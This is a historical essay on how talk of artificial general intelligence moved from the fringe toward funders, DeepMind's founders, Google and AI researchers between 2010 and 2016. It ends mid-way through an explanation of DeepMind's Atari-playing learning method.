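# How expectations of artificial general intelligence spread from companies and funders to AI researchers, 2010–2016

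## What did AGI mean in 2010, and how did AI researchers regard it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that could do roughly all the intellectual tasks a person can. In 2010 nobody knew how to build one, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) risked ridicule if they said at a scientific conference that they intended to try. By the end of 2016 two well-funded laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, aimed to build AGI, donors were paying academics to study its dangers, and governments had begun to mention AGI in official reports.

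All the AI in use in 2010 was narrow AI, built for one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Researchers who wanted to discuss more general AI without embarrassment tended to call it human-level AI, an older term than AGI. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, used the term in his 2005 *AI Magazine* article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He proposed testing whether machines could do most of the work that people do for pay.

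Strictly, "human-level" describes how capable a system is, and "general" describes how broad its abilities are. Pei Wang of Temple University and Ben Goertzel of the software company Novamente, who preferred the newer term, "AGI", emphasized breadth. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the foundations of AGI, they describe intelligence as "a general-purpose capability" that extends to fundamentally new areas. In practice, most people used the two terms for much the same goal.

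### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, made the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on the arms races that new technologies might set off. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any part of an industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could do things like run a mine or a factory, fly an aircraft or plan a battle.

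Gubrud's paper seems not to have helped spread the phrase. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls learning of the paper only some years after he had begun using the phrase. In 2002 or so, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him at a failed internet start-up called Webmind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the alternatives had problems. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured, implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for John Searle's hypothesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Legg's phrase also echoed the "g factor", the general intelligence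 that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) gives a slightly different account, in which Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss coined the term together in 2002. In both accounts, people in one small circle coined it for a book.

Goertzel remembers his and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* as coming out in 2005. Springer published the hardcover on 30 November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007, which is probably why both 2006 and 2007 appear as its date. Goertzel also places the second AGI conference in 2010, although the series began in 2008 and Baum, in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, describes surveying experts at a meeting called AGI-09. Each error is only about a year, but Goertzel is the best-placed witness, and much of the early history of AGI rests on what its participants remember.

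Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote in their preface that they were naming a body of work that had so far kept "a very low profile" and that differed from ordinary AI research in its focus on "engineering general intelligence in the short term". The term therefore entered the literature with a claim about timing. Legg, by contrast, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that he "didn't have an especially clear definition" and had thought of AGI more as a field of study than as a machine (*Are you feeling it?*, MIT Technology Review, 2025).

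Few people took up the name. About 40 researchers came to a workshop in 2006, according to Wang's online overview of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*. An annual conference followed from 2008, and the organisers often timed it to coincide with the big mainstream AI meetings. Goertzel thinks that without the conference the book "would have just come and gone". More students came each year, but the field remained tiny. In 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and critic of the AGI movement, counted about 20 papers a year at the conference and 47 papers in ten years in the community's own journal. A single computer vision journal that Brooks had co-founded in 1987 had published 2,080 articles by then.

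### Possible, near, dangerous

Someone who says that AGI deserves attention may mean that it is possible, that it is near, or that it would be dangerous, and each claim needs different evidence. The usual argument that AGI is possible is that the human brain is a physical object and is already generally intelligent. How near AGI is depends on how fast the field is moving and how much work remains, which is much harder to judge. Whether it would be dangerous depends on what the machine would do, or what people would do with it, and a person can believe in the danger while expecting AGI to be at least a century away.

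Brooks wrote that general intelligence had always been the goal of AI researchers but that it "isn't coming any time soon", and he had little patience with those he called "AGI alarmists". Goertzel thought AGI was possible and near but did not expect disaster, unlike Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and has put the chance of catastrophe as high as 99.5%. Gubrud thought that AGI might arrive within the first few decades of the twenty-first century and that it would be dangerous. He most feared that rival states would arm themselves with it.

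"Near" was also a loose term. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said on the company's podcast, *DeepMind* (2022), that he had always put the odds of AGI arriving around 2030 at about 50-50. An enthusiast in 2010 could therefore think AGI was twenty years away and still worth starting on.

### Why the wider field kept away

AI researchers had not always avoided the subject. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues sought funding for a summer workshop on what they called "artificial intelligence", based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Brooks thinks the goal of human-level performance drew most researchers into AI for its first sixty years. The founders were also confident. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Minsky predicted in 1970 that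 machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics".

No such machines appeared, and the field went through AI winters, periods when funding and interest fell after promises went unmet. One came in the 1970s; in Britain it followed a scathing review of the field by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. Another came in the 1980s, and Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace how this one changed the way researchers worked. Until then, governments had given AI large grants with little oversight, and rival camps had pursued competing theories of how to make a machine think, with no agreed way of telling who was ahead. As the money shrank, the US government pushed the field towards benchmarking, in which researchers are given a task of military or commercial interest and a standard set of examples, and compete to write the program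 that predicts the right answers most accurately.

Benchmarks let funders see progress quickly, but they made general intelligence awkward to work on, because nobody had a dataset on which to score it. A young researcher could publish a two-point gain in speech recognition, whereas it is hard to see what the equivalent would have been for a thinking machine. Koch and Peterson date the benchmarking era from 1987 to 2011, so many of the researchers AGI enthusiasts met at conferences in 2010 had spent their whole careers in it. In a talk, Wang (2007) dated the turn to special-purpose systems earlier, to the 1970s and 1980s, and attributed it partly to the difficulty of the original problem of building a thinking machine.

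Brooks disputes that the field simply gave up on human-level intelligence. He says researchers spent decades writing programs that stacked imaginary blocks because, with the tools they had, this was a way to make progress on problems that would matter for human-level intelligence later. If he is right, the AGI community and other AI researchers disagreed about timing and method, and the name "AGI" was bound to annoy. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their effort on lesser things. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described it more kindly, as an attempt by people who disliked the field's narrowing to return to its original goal.

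AGI was also associated with futurists such as Kurzweil, who were the best-known believers in human-level machines. Kurzweil wrote of a coming "singularity", a point at which technology would advance too fast for people to foresee what followed. Scientists who had to justify their grants had reason to avoid being linked with such predictions.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The closest thing to an official view from these years comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. According to AAAI's *Report from the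 Panel Chairs*, their task was to address the "myths and potential realities" behind public anxiety about AI and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines. They met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009, after months of discussion by email and telephone. Several members presented highlights that July at IJCAI, the field's international conference.

The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, August 2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion (in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves), a "coming singularity", and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Panel members who looked into these fears suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention back to shorter-term problems. Other members examined some of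 those shorter-term problems, including privacy, criminal uses of AI, and who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm.

The chairs had chosen Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. They added that the resemblance went no further. The biologists had faced a sudden and fast-moving capability, while AI had progressed steadily, at a pace its own scientists openly called "somewhat disappointing".

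This judgment concerned danger and, less directly, nearness. Horvitz and Selman did not discuss whether human-level machines are possible, and their text uses neither "AGI" nor "human-level AI". They also recorded some dissent from the general calm. Some panellists wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly, and the panel felt that methods for verifying the behaviour of complex systems deserved more research. Because the text is a summary by two chairs and not a poll, it cannot show how many of the 25 held each view. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped", so their source seems to have mattered about as much as their content.

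### Legg's "lunatic fringe"

How researchers treated AGI enthusiasts in person is harder to document, and Legg gives the most vivid account. He said on the 2022 podcast that ten or twelve years earlier the whole notion of AGI had been "lunatic fringe", and that people in the field would "literally just roll their eyes and just walk away". He said this had happened to him several times, and that some of the same people had since applied for jobs at DeepMind.

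That last detail is a reason for caution, because Legg is a founder of a company that became famous, and a story in which experts scoffed flatters both him and the company. He has also told the story slightly differently at different times. In the interview with Heaven, he used "lunatic fringe" about the early 2000s and said that in 2010 there was "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences".

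Others broadly support Legg's account. Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and had sat on the AAAI panel, told Heaven that he had thought the idea of AGI loony, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate in Legg's favor. Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AGI "used to be a dirty word", though he has as much of a stake in the story as Legg. All of them were talking many years afterwards. Wang was milder in his overview of the field, writing that human-level AI had become "less taboo (though still far from popular)" by the time the AGI meetings began. The contempt was probably real, but nobody measured how widespread it was. It is also unclear exactly what the researchers who dismissed AGI were rejecting. Given what Brooks says about the field's own ambitions, a fair guess is that most of them did not dispute that AGI was possible but found it absurd to announce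 that one was about to build it.

### Learning machines and the 2012 ImageNet result

Ambitious claims became easier to believe after a success with a method that many researchers had abandoned. Readers need three technical terms to understand that success and much of what came later.

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programmers write a procedure that adjusts a program's internal numbers until its answers fit a large set of examples, such as labeled photographs, rather than writing out the rules for a task themselves. The program is judged mainly by whether it then gives the right answers for new examples.

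Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it to make the error smaller. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers. Brooks notes that most networks in the 1980s had two or three layers, compared with as many as 12 in newer ones, and he warns outsiders not to mistake depth for understanding.

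Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error with a numerical reward, so nobody has to show it the correct action. A program learning a game tries moves, collects points, and gradually learns to favour the moves that lead to a higher total, even when the points arrive much later.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a deep learning system in the annual ImageNet contest, a benchmark of the kind Koch and Peterson describe. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Each program then had to sort new pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. The Toronto entry got all five guesses wrong on 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

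This was a triumph of narrow AI, since the system could only label photographs. It bore on AGI indirectly, by suggesting that other problems thought to need new ideas might also be solved with more computing power and data. Selman pointed out in his slides that the core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more of both. He read the success of deep learning as support for the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", roughly, that machines fall short of people mainly for want of computing power. Koch and Peterson, who were writing a decade later and were unenthusiastic about the outcome, also argue that deep learning won because it gained most from large datasets and faster machines, without any major intellectual advance.

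Selman emphasized perception even more. For fifty years, researchers had written reasoning and planning programs on the assumption that someone would eventually supply the visual and auditory input. Now machines were starting to see and hear, and researchers could begin to combine perception with reasoning and planning.

Selman acknowledged an obvious gap in the argument from photographs to general intelligence, and still listed common sense as an unknown. His example was a sentence in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam." A person sees at once that "it" means the table, but whether a machine could was an open question. He also observed that nobody had predicted the advance in deep learning. Experts who had just misjudged their own field could less credibly assure outsiders that AGI was far off, though enthusiasts were no better able to predict when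 it would arrive.

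## How did DeepMind find money and staff for AGI before 2014?

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist from London, told a conference beside San Francisco Bay that he would be talking about "different approaches to building… AGI", pausing before the last word. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine 1843, suggests that Hassabis had only just noticed he was saying his ambition out loud. It also describes him trying to control his nerves, so he may have paused simply because he was nervous.

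Hassabis had a very friendly audience at the Singularity Summit, a conference named after the runaway technological change that Kurzweil predicted. Other talks included "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies". His had a drier title, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". He was also something of an outsider there because, according to UnHerd, he did not know Kurzweil's books.

Hassabis told the audience that researchers had tried two routes to AGI and that both were mistaken. In symbolic AI, researchers try to write down every rule a thinking system would need, but he thought the mind was too subtle for that. Others try to copy the brain's physical wiring in software. He compared the size of that job to mapping every star in the universe, and he thought the wiring was the wrong level to study anyway, since nobody would learn how Excel works by examining a computer's transistors.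 He proposed to study the general methods the brain uses to process information and build those into a machine. For instance, recent studies suggested that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general lessons from them, and a program might do the same.

This was both an argument that AGI is possible and a plan for research. Hodson thinks Hassabis may have been overconfident about the neuroscience, and points out that in 2018 an Australian team questioned findings from Hassabis's doctorate. But the plan only needed hints good enough to help researchers choose what to try first, not a finished theory of the brain.

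At 13, Hassabis was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. As a teenager he programmed Theme Park, a video game that sold 15 million copies, and he later ran a games studio, Elixir, which he shut down in 2005 after several flops. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), studying memory and imagination. There, in 2009, he met Legg, a postdoctoral researcher. Their third co-founder was Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis's whom TIME describes as a progressive activist. Hassabis officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010. The first public sign of the company had been the logo on his opening slide that August.

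### Peter Thiel's investment

Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation to the summit. Hodson calls the lecture an alibi, because Hassabis wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley billionaire who funded the summit.

Hassabis got his chance to talk to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which follows a New York Times account, he opened with chess rather than AI because he knew Thiel loved the game. He talked about the bishop and the knight, which players value equally although they have quite different strengths. Thiel invited him back the next day with Legg and Suleyman, and later invested.

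According to the newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. This is broadly consistent with the earlier version, and Legg already knew that circle, since the Singularity Institute had once given him a $10,000 prize. If Mallaby is right, Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first large investor even though he was one of the people most frightened of AGI.

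According to Hodson, DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Business Insider reports Thiel's share as about $2.25 million, which was roughly £1.4 million at the time, so both figures probably describe the same investment. This was a lot of money for three founders with no product, but a small investment for Thiel. His venture capital firm raised a $250 million fund in 2010, according to the encyclopedia entry *Founders Fund*, and DeepMind's share would have been less than 1% of that.

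Hassabis has never explained why he wanted Thiel in particular, but Thiel's own views may explain why he would back something that most AI researchers found embarrassing. In a talk at the 2009 summit, Thiel had said that his biggest fear about the future was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. He thought the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline. Since he believed advanced AI was possible and desirable but worried that it was too far off, he had a reason to pay for an attempt even if the odds were poor.

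Mallaby adds that AGI's unpopularity was part of its appeal to Thiel, who liked to make contrarian investments. Venture investors expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few enormous successes to pay for the rest. If everyone can see that a company is promising, they bid up its price, and even a success may not return much. In 2010 hardly anyone was bidding for a company that wanted to build AGI, so the scorn that Legg met at conferences may have made DeepMind cheaper for investors who did not share it.

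Thiel's main objection seems to have been to London. Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel had never before invested outside the United States, perhaps not even outside the West Coast, and thought that nobody could create a successful big technology company anywhere else. A review of Mallaby in the newsletter AI Book Review reports that Thiel compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia. Hassabis's memories of persuading him are not quite consistent, since he said both that Thiel decided within the first meeting and that "eventually we convinced him" there were good reasons to be in London.

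### Vicarious, a second company with the same backer

In 2010, the year DeepMind was founded, Dileep George and Scott Phoenix founded Vicarious in California. Like DeepMind, it aimed to build machines with broad, human-like intelligence by borrowing principles from the brain. George had written his Stanford doctorate on "How the brain might work" and had co-founded an earlier brain-inspired company, Numenta, with Jeff Hawkins, who wrote the popular book *On Intelligence*. Legg recommended the book to beginners as a fun read but said it contained nothing very original. By February 2011, newspapers were reporting that early Facebook executives had invested in Vicarious. Its backers were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Peter Thiel.

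In its first year, DeepMind was less exceptional than it looks in hindsight. A scientist with a theory about the brain and no product could raise money for something close to AGI, and at least two teams did. Thiel funded both, so the two cases show that he and some of his acquaintances would back such work, not that investors in general had come to believe in AGI. The funding also did not determine which company would become important. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious through a robotics subsidiary in 2022, and George and the research division went to DeepMind.

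### What the founders told different people

DeepMind's founders were open with investors about their goal of building AGI. In their original business plan, they described an "ingenuity gap" between the difficulty of society's problems and the limits of the human brain. Their examples included keeping the financial system stable, two years after it had nearly collapsed, and feeding a growing population. They wrote that "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) is the solution to this problem". Barrington's *The Infinity Machine by Sebastian Mallaby (2026)* quotes the plan from Mallaby.

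Hassabis gave different audiences different reasons to care. At the summit, where people already believed AGI was worth having, he argued about method. With Thiel, he started by talking about chess. For people who asked about revenue, he had sketched a business model in which DeepMind would design games and use the income to pay for research. His work on the game Theme Park made this plan more believable than it would have been from most neuroscientists. DeepMind's mission statement, which was short enough for any audience, was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

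The founders also wanted different things from AGI. Millicosm describes Legg talking about radical life extension and Hassabis dreaming of working out how proteins fold, while Suleyman was more interested in practical problems and "was never a believer in that sort of thing". If that is fair to Suleyman, one of the company's three founders did not fully share the expectation on which it was raising money.

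Not every investor followed the argument. AI Book Review quotes one who complained that speaking with Hassabis "almost made your brain break". Another early backer, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026), called the project "finding God's algorithm". Neither remark suggests that the investor had worked through the neuroscience. They probably invested because of Hassabis himself and the large reward they could expect if he was right.

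Hassabis has since told an audience in London that DeepMind's founders expected from the start to succeed, which "seems crazy, because nothing was working" in AI research at the time (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*).

### Legg's forecast

Legg had publicly predicted dates for AGI before DeepMind existed. On 31 October 2009 he gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the final slide, which set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

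Legg explained his reasoning five weeks later, on 7 December 2009, in a blog post called *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. The speed of the fastest supercomputers had grown exponentially for decades, and he expected it to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold back AGI, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

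He looked to neuroscience for those. The brain appeared to use reinforcement learning, and leading experts told him they already had a pretty good idea how. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was "the really tough nut to crack", and he doubted that neuroscientists would be much help with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning researchers would solve the problem first. He thought that within ten years, methods such as deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, would be powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI.

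Legg wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He now gave a probability distribution, with 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the average, and a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman, who studied the risks of AI, asked how Legg could be so sure when other well-informed people disagreed, and said the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted this was quite likely a selection bias. He added that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

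On 31 December 2011, a year after DeepMind was founded, Legg announced that he was leaving the forecast unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". He also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language for itself and could solve simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, separate programs could do rudimentary versions of these things, but nobody had combined them all in one system.

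Writers usually shorten all this to a 50% chance by 2028, which is a fair summary if the year is treated as approximate. Legg gave that figure in an interview for the online forum LessWrong, also in 2011, along with 10% by 2018 and 90% by 2050, if no global catastrophe halted progress. These figures differ slightly from those on his blog. A log-normal curve has a long tail of late dates that pulls its mean above its median, so a curve that starts at the end of 2011 and has Legg's mean and mode has its median in about 2027. His estimates for later dates differ more. In 2009 he had left at most a 10% chance for all the years after 2036, while in the interview he left 10% for the years after 2050.

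In the interview Legg also called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he did not think anybody had a good estimate. Yet he had just helped to start a company to build AGI, which he believed was fairly near. Part of his explanation was that researchers could not make a machine safe while they had no idea how it would work. He thought abstract analysis of AGI's dangers would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

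He also said he would think AGI was getting close once a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceived on the screen and carry its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind was soon working on the first of these abilities with Atari games.

Legg probably did not choose his dates to excite investors, since he first made the forecast before he co-founded DeepMind. He told TIME that he made it more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer who had just read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His date has barely changed since then. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he recently gave even odds by 2028 for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, with "full AGI" three to six years later. In 2009 he had written only of "roughly human level AGI", so it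 is hard to tell whether he is still forecasting the same thing.

### Hiring people who could talk about AGI

DeepMind needed the money to hire researchers, but most researchers thought its goal of AGI was silly. Legg suspected that some were hiding an interest in it. In the comments on his 2009 post, he wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no online presence and left AGI out of their papers for fear that academic colleagues would think them cranks. If so, DeepMind could not find sympathetic scientists just by reading what they published.

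Legg told TIME that he would often talk to job candidates about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, to "see how they react to it". Many found the subject "completely bonkers". He wanted to know how comfortable they were thinking about things beyond the current state of the art, which he considered an important quality in a recruit. He did not say when he began doing this, but he had been DeepMind's chief scientist from the start.

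Interviews like these would have changed who worked at DeepMind more than what anyone believed. A company that turns away people who laugh at AGI will end up with staff who take it seriously, even if opinion in the wider field has not changed. Agreement among DeepMind's employees was therefore never good evidence that AGI was near. The screening was also far from complete. In 2023, an internal group that Legg had started for AGI enthusiasts had about 600 members, roughly a quarter of the staff. Many employees who believed in AGI may not have joined, but the figure gives little reason to think that most of the staff were zealous about it.

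Researchers had good reasons to join DeepMind even if they didn't believe in AGI. Current and former employees told Hodson that Hassabis's research programme was one of the company's greatest strengths, and Hodson describes it as important work "free from the pressures of academia". A scientist could spend years on a hard problem without needing to win the next grant. The surroundings were also familiar, because DeepMind's first office was in the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from UCL.

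The choice of reinforcement learning probably helped DeepMind recruit. Legg complained that many people had told him over the years that it had nothing to do with AGI. But it was a respectable subject with its own textbook, and somebody who cared only about reinforcement learning could work on it at DeepMind and leave the talk of AGI to the founders. David Silver, the most important specialist, had to be won back. He had worked with Hassabis at Elixir, where he spent sleepless nights preparing demonstrations of an overambitious game and eventually quit, burnt out. Millicosm reports that he was still sore about it when DeepMind began. He later joined to work on the Atari games.

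DeepMind's London location, which had worried Thiel, helped it hire. Many of its early staff came from Europe, where Google and Facebook were not yet recruiting hard. Speaking with hindsight in 2026, Hassabis told the audience in London that he had known there was "incredible talent that was being overlooked in the U.S." and that DeepMind would face no competition for four or five years. Hodson, writing in 2019 without Hassabis's cooperation, reached much the same view and thought that hiring good people early was perhaps the company's greatest accomplishment.

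### Later rounds, and why Thiel stopped

DeepMind raised more money and gained investors after the first round. Neuron Makers names the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, who invested through his firm Horizons Ventures, among the early backers. Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX, acquired a small stake.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, also invested in DeepMind, though not in its first round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, far too little to control it. People often pair him with Thiel as if the two had launched DeepMind together. Both also gave money to groups concerned with the risks of AI, so the pairing makes it look as though donors to those groups created the company. Tallinn has called one such description "moderately misleading".

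By late 2012 Thiel was no longer willing to invest because, Mallaby reports, he found AI too expensive and too mainstream. By Legg's account, scientists were still rolling their eyes at AGI, so Thiel probably meant that AI had become mainstream among technology companies. After the Toronto team won the ImageNet contest in the autumn of 2012, large technology companies began competing for the few people who understood deep learning. This raised salaries and the price of start-ups, whether or not the companies believed in AGI. Thiel had invested because nobody else was bidding, so the competition was enough reason for him to stop. It also suggests that investment in DeepMind's methods began to grow before most researchers accepted its goal.

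DeepMind was now paying those rising salaries without its first large backer. Millicosm, following Mallaby, says that Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California, hated it, and came to see a sale as the only way out. Hodson writes instead that there was "plenty of cash on hand" and that Hassabis did not need to sell. Mallaby had more than 30 hours of conversation with Hassabis, whereas Hodson relied on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, after Hassabis declined to be interviewed. The two accounts could both be right, because a company can have enough money for the coming year without knowing how to pay for a project that its founders expect to last for decades.

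## What changed when Google bought DeepMind?

On 26 January 2014 Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind, which sold nothing to consumers. The company's website was just a landing page with contact details and a few basic facts, according to Android Police's *Google acquires artificial intelligence startup DeepMind for a rumored $500 million* (2014). Even the lowest price journalists reported, £240 million, was 120 times what DeepMind had raised in its first round. Researchers who thought DeepMind's goal was silly now had to explain why one of the world's richest companies had paid so much for the startup.

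Journalists looked for an ordinary business reason. Android Police suggested that DeepMind's work could improve recommendation systems. The Verge treated the deal as part of Google's fast-growing robotics programme, noting that Google had bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics a month earlier. Netimperative's *Google buys UK artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) connected the deal with marketing automation and big data. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), from the news agency AFP, came closer to the founders' aim. It quoted a description of the company as building "general-purpose learning algorithms", a much tamer phrase than AGI. Readers that week learned that AI had become expensive, but they could easily have missed that DeepMind was trying to build a machine as capable as a person.

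### Why Google and not Facebook or Musk

Facebook and Elon Musk had also wanted to buy DeepMind. Musk may have accidentally prompted Google to buy the company by bragging about his stake in it to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, according to a review of Mallaby's history posted on the forum LessWrong. In early 2014 Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity.

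Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, was the first to report Facebook's interest, writing for the technology news site The Information on the day of the deal. The Verge repeated the report and added that nobody knew why Facebook's talks had failed. According to the *Book Review*'s summary of Mallaby's account, Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis talked to Mark Zuckerberg and decided that Zuckerberg could not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

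This story flatters Hassabis and emerged long after the sale. But if he did turn down a higher offer for that reason, his refusal is better evidence of what he believed than anything he told investors, because it cost him money.

Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power, which DeepMind would otherwise have had to keep raising money to buy. Mallaby says little about why Hassabis refused Musk. Millicosm suspects that Musk might not have been able to raise enough money with Thiel no longer investing, and notes that accounts conflict over whether Musk or Google offered DeepMind more independence.

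Google's own belief in AGI is less clear. Page was enthusiastic about DeepMind. *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014), a profile of Hassabis published that December, reports that Page "gushed about Hassabis" at the TED conference in Vancouver earlier that year. Page also held that worrying about AI replacing humanity was "speciesist", which appalled Musk. This view suggests that Page thought such AI was possible. But Mallaby describes tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Page's successor at Google, who was more concerned with the near term. DeepMind seems to have won over Google's founders more than the company as a whole.

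### Four prices for one company

Google refused to say what it had paid. Netimperative reported £240 million, then about $400 million. Android Police had heard that the price could be as high as $500 million, and The Information put it at more than $500 million. In December, *Google’s Intelligence Designer* gave the price as £400 million, or $650 million.

The lowest figure is $400 million and the highest is £400 million, which was about $660 million at the time. At least one of them probably arose when a journalist copied the number with the wrong currency sign, but that does not explain the figures of around $500 million.

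### The ethics board

Efrati also reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* called this the stranger part of the story, since DeepMind had reportedly made the board a condition of the sale. The magazine wrote that it had "no idea" what exactly that meant.

The condition made more sense for a company whose chief scientist, Legg, had called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview than for one that was going to improve recommendations. Outsiders who knew about the interview could conclude that the founders meant what they said about AGI and had used their bargaining power to prepare for it, even though their best program at the time played video games.

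Still, the condition was ambiguous. The Verge took the board's purpose to be preventing abuse of the technology, which could as easily mean surveillance or weapons as a machine beyond human control. Suleyman, the founder who pressed Google hardest for a board, consistently focused on "medium to large risks" from AI, according to the *Book Review*, and those need not involve AGI. Wanting a board to deal with danger also doesn't imply expecting AGI soon, since someone who expected it in a hundred years might want one too.

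Outsiders also could not learn much from what the board did. Google and DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on it, and its membership was still not public two years after the sale. A DeepMind safety board met at SpaceX in August 2015, with Musk among the guests. In public, the promise of a board mattered mostly as a sign that a serious company thought AI dangerous enough to need one.

### How a program learned Atari games

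DeepMind's results gave people a better reason to take it seriously. About seven weeks before the sale, the workshop paper *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) described a program that learned to play games from the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s. The program received the screen image, the score, a list of possible moves and a signal when the game ended, but nobody told it the rules or what the objects on the screen were.

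The program first reduced each picture to an 84 by 84 grid of grey pixels and stacked the latest four together, because a single picture does not show which way a ball is travelling. From this stack, a neural network estimated, for each possible move, the total reward the program would collect if it made that move and then played as well as it could, with later rewards counting for less. The program usually made the move with the highest estimate, but it made some moves at random to find better tactics. All its moves were random at first, and one in ten were random after the first million frames.

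At the start the estimates were worthless, and the program had to improve them from experience. After each move it stored four things: the pictures before the move, the move itself, the reward, and the pictures that followed. It then drew 32 of these stored experiences at random and adjusted the network's weights to bring each estimate closer to a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

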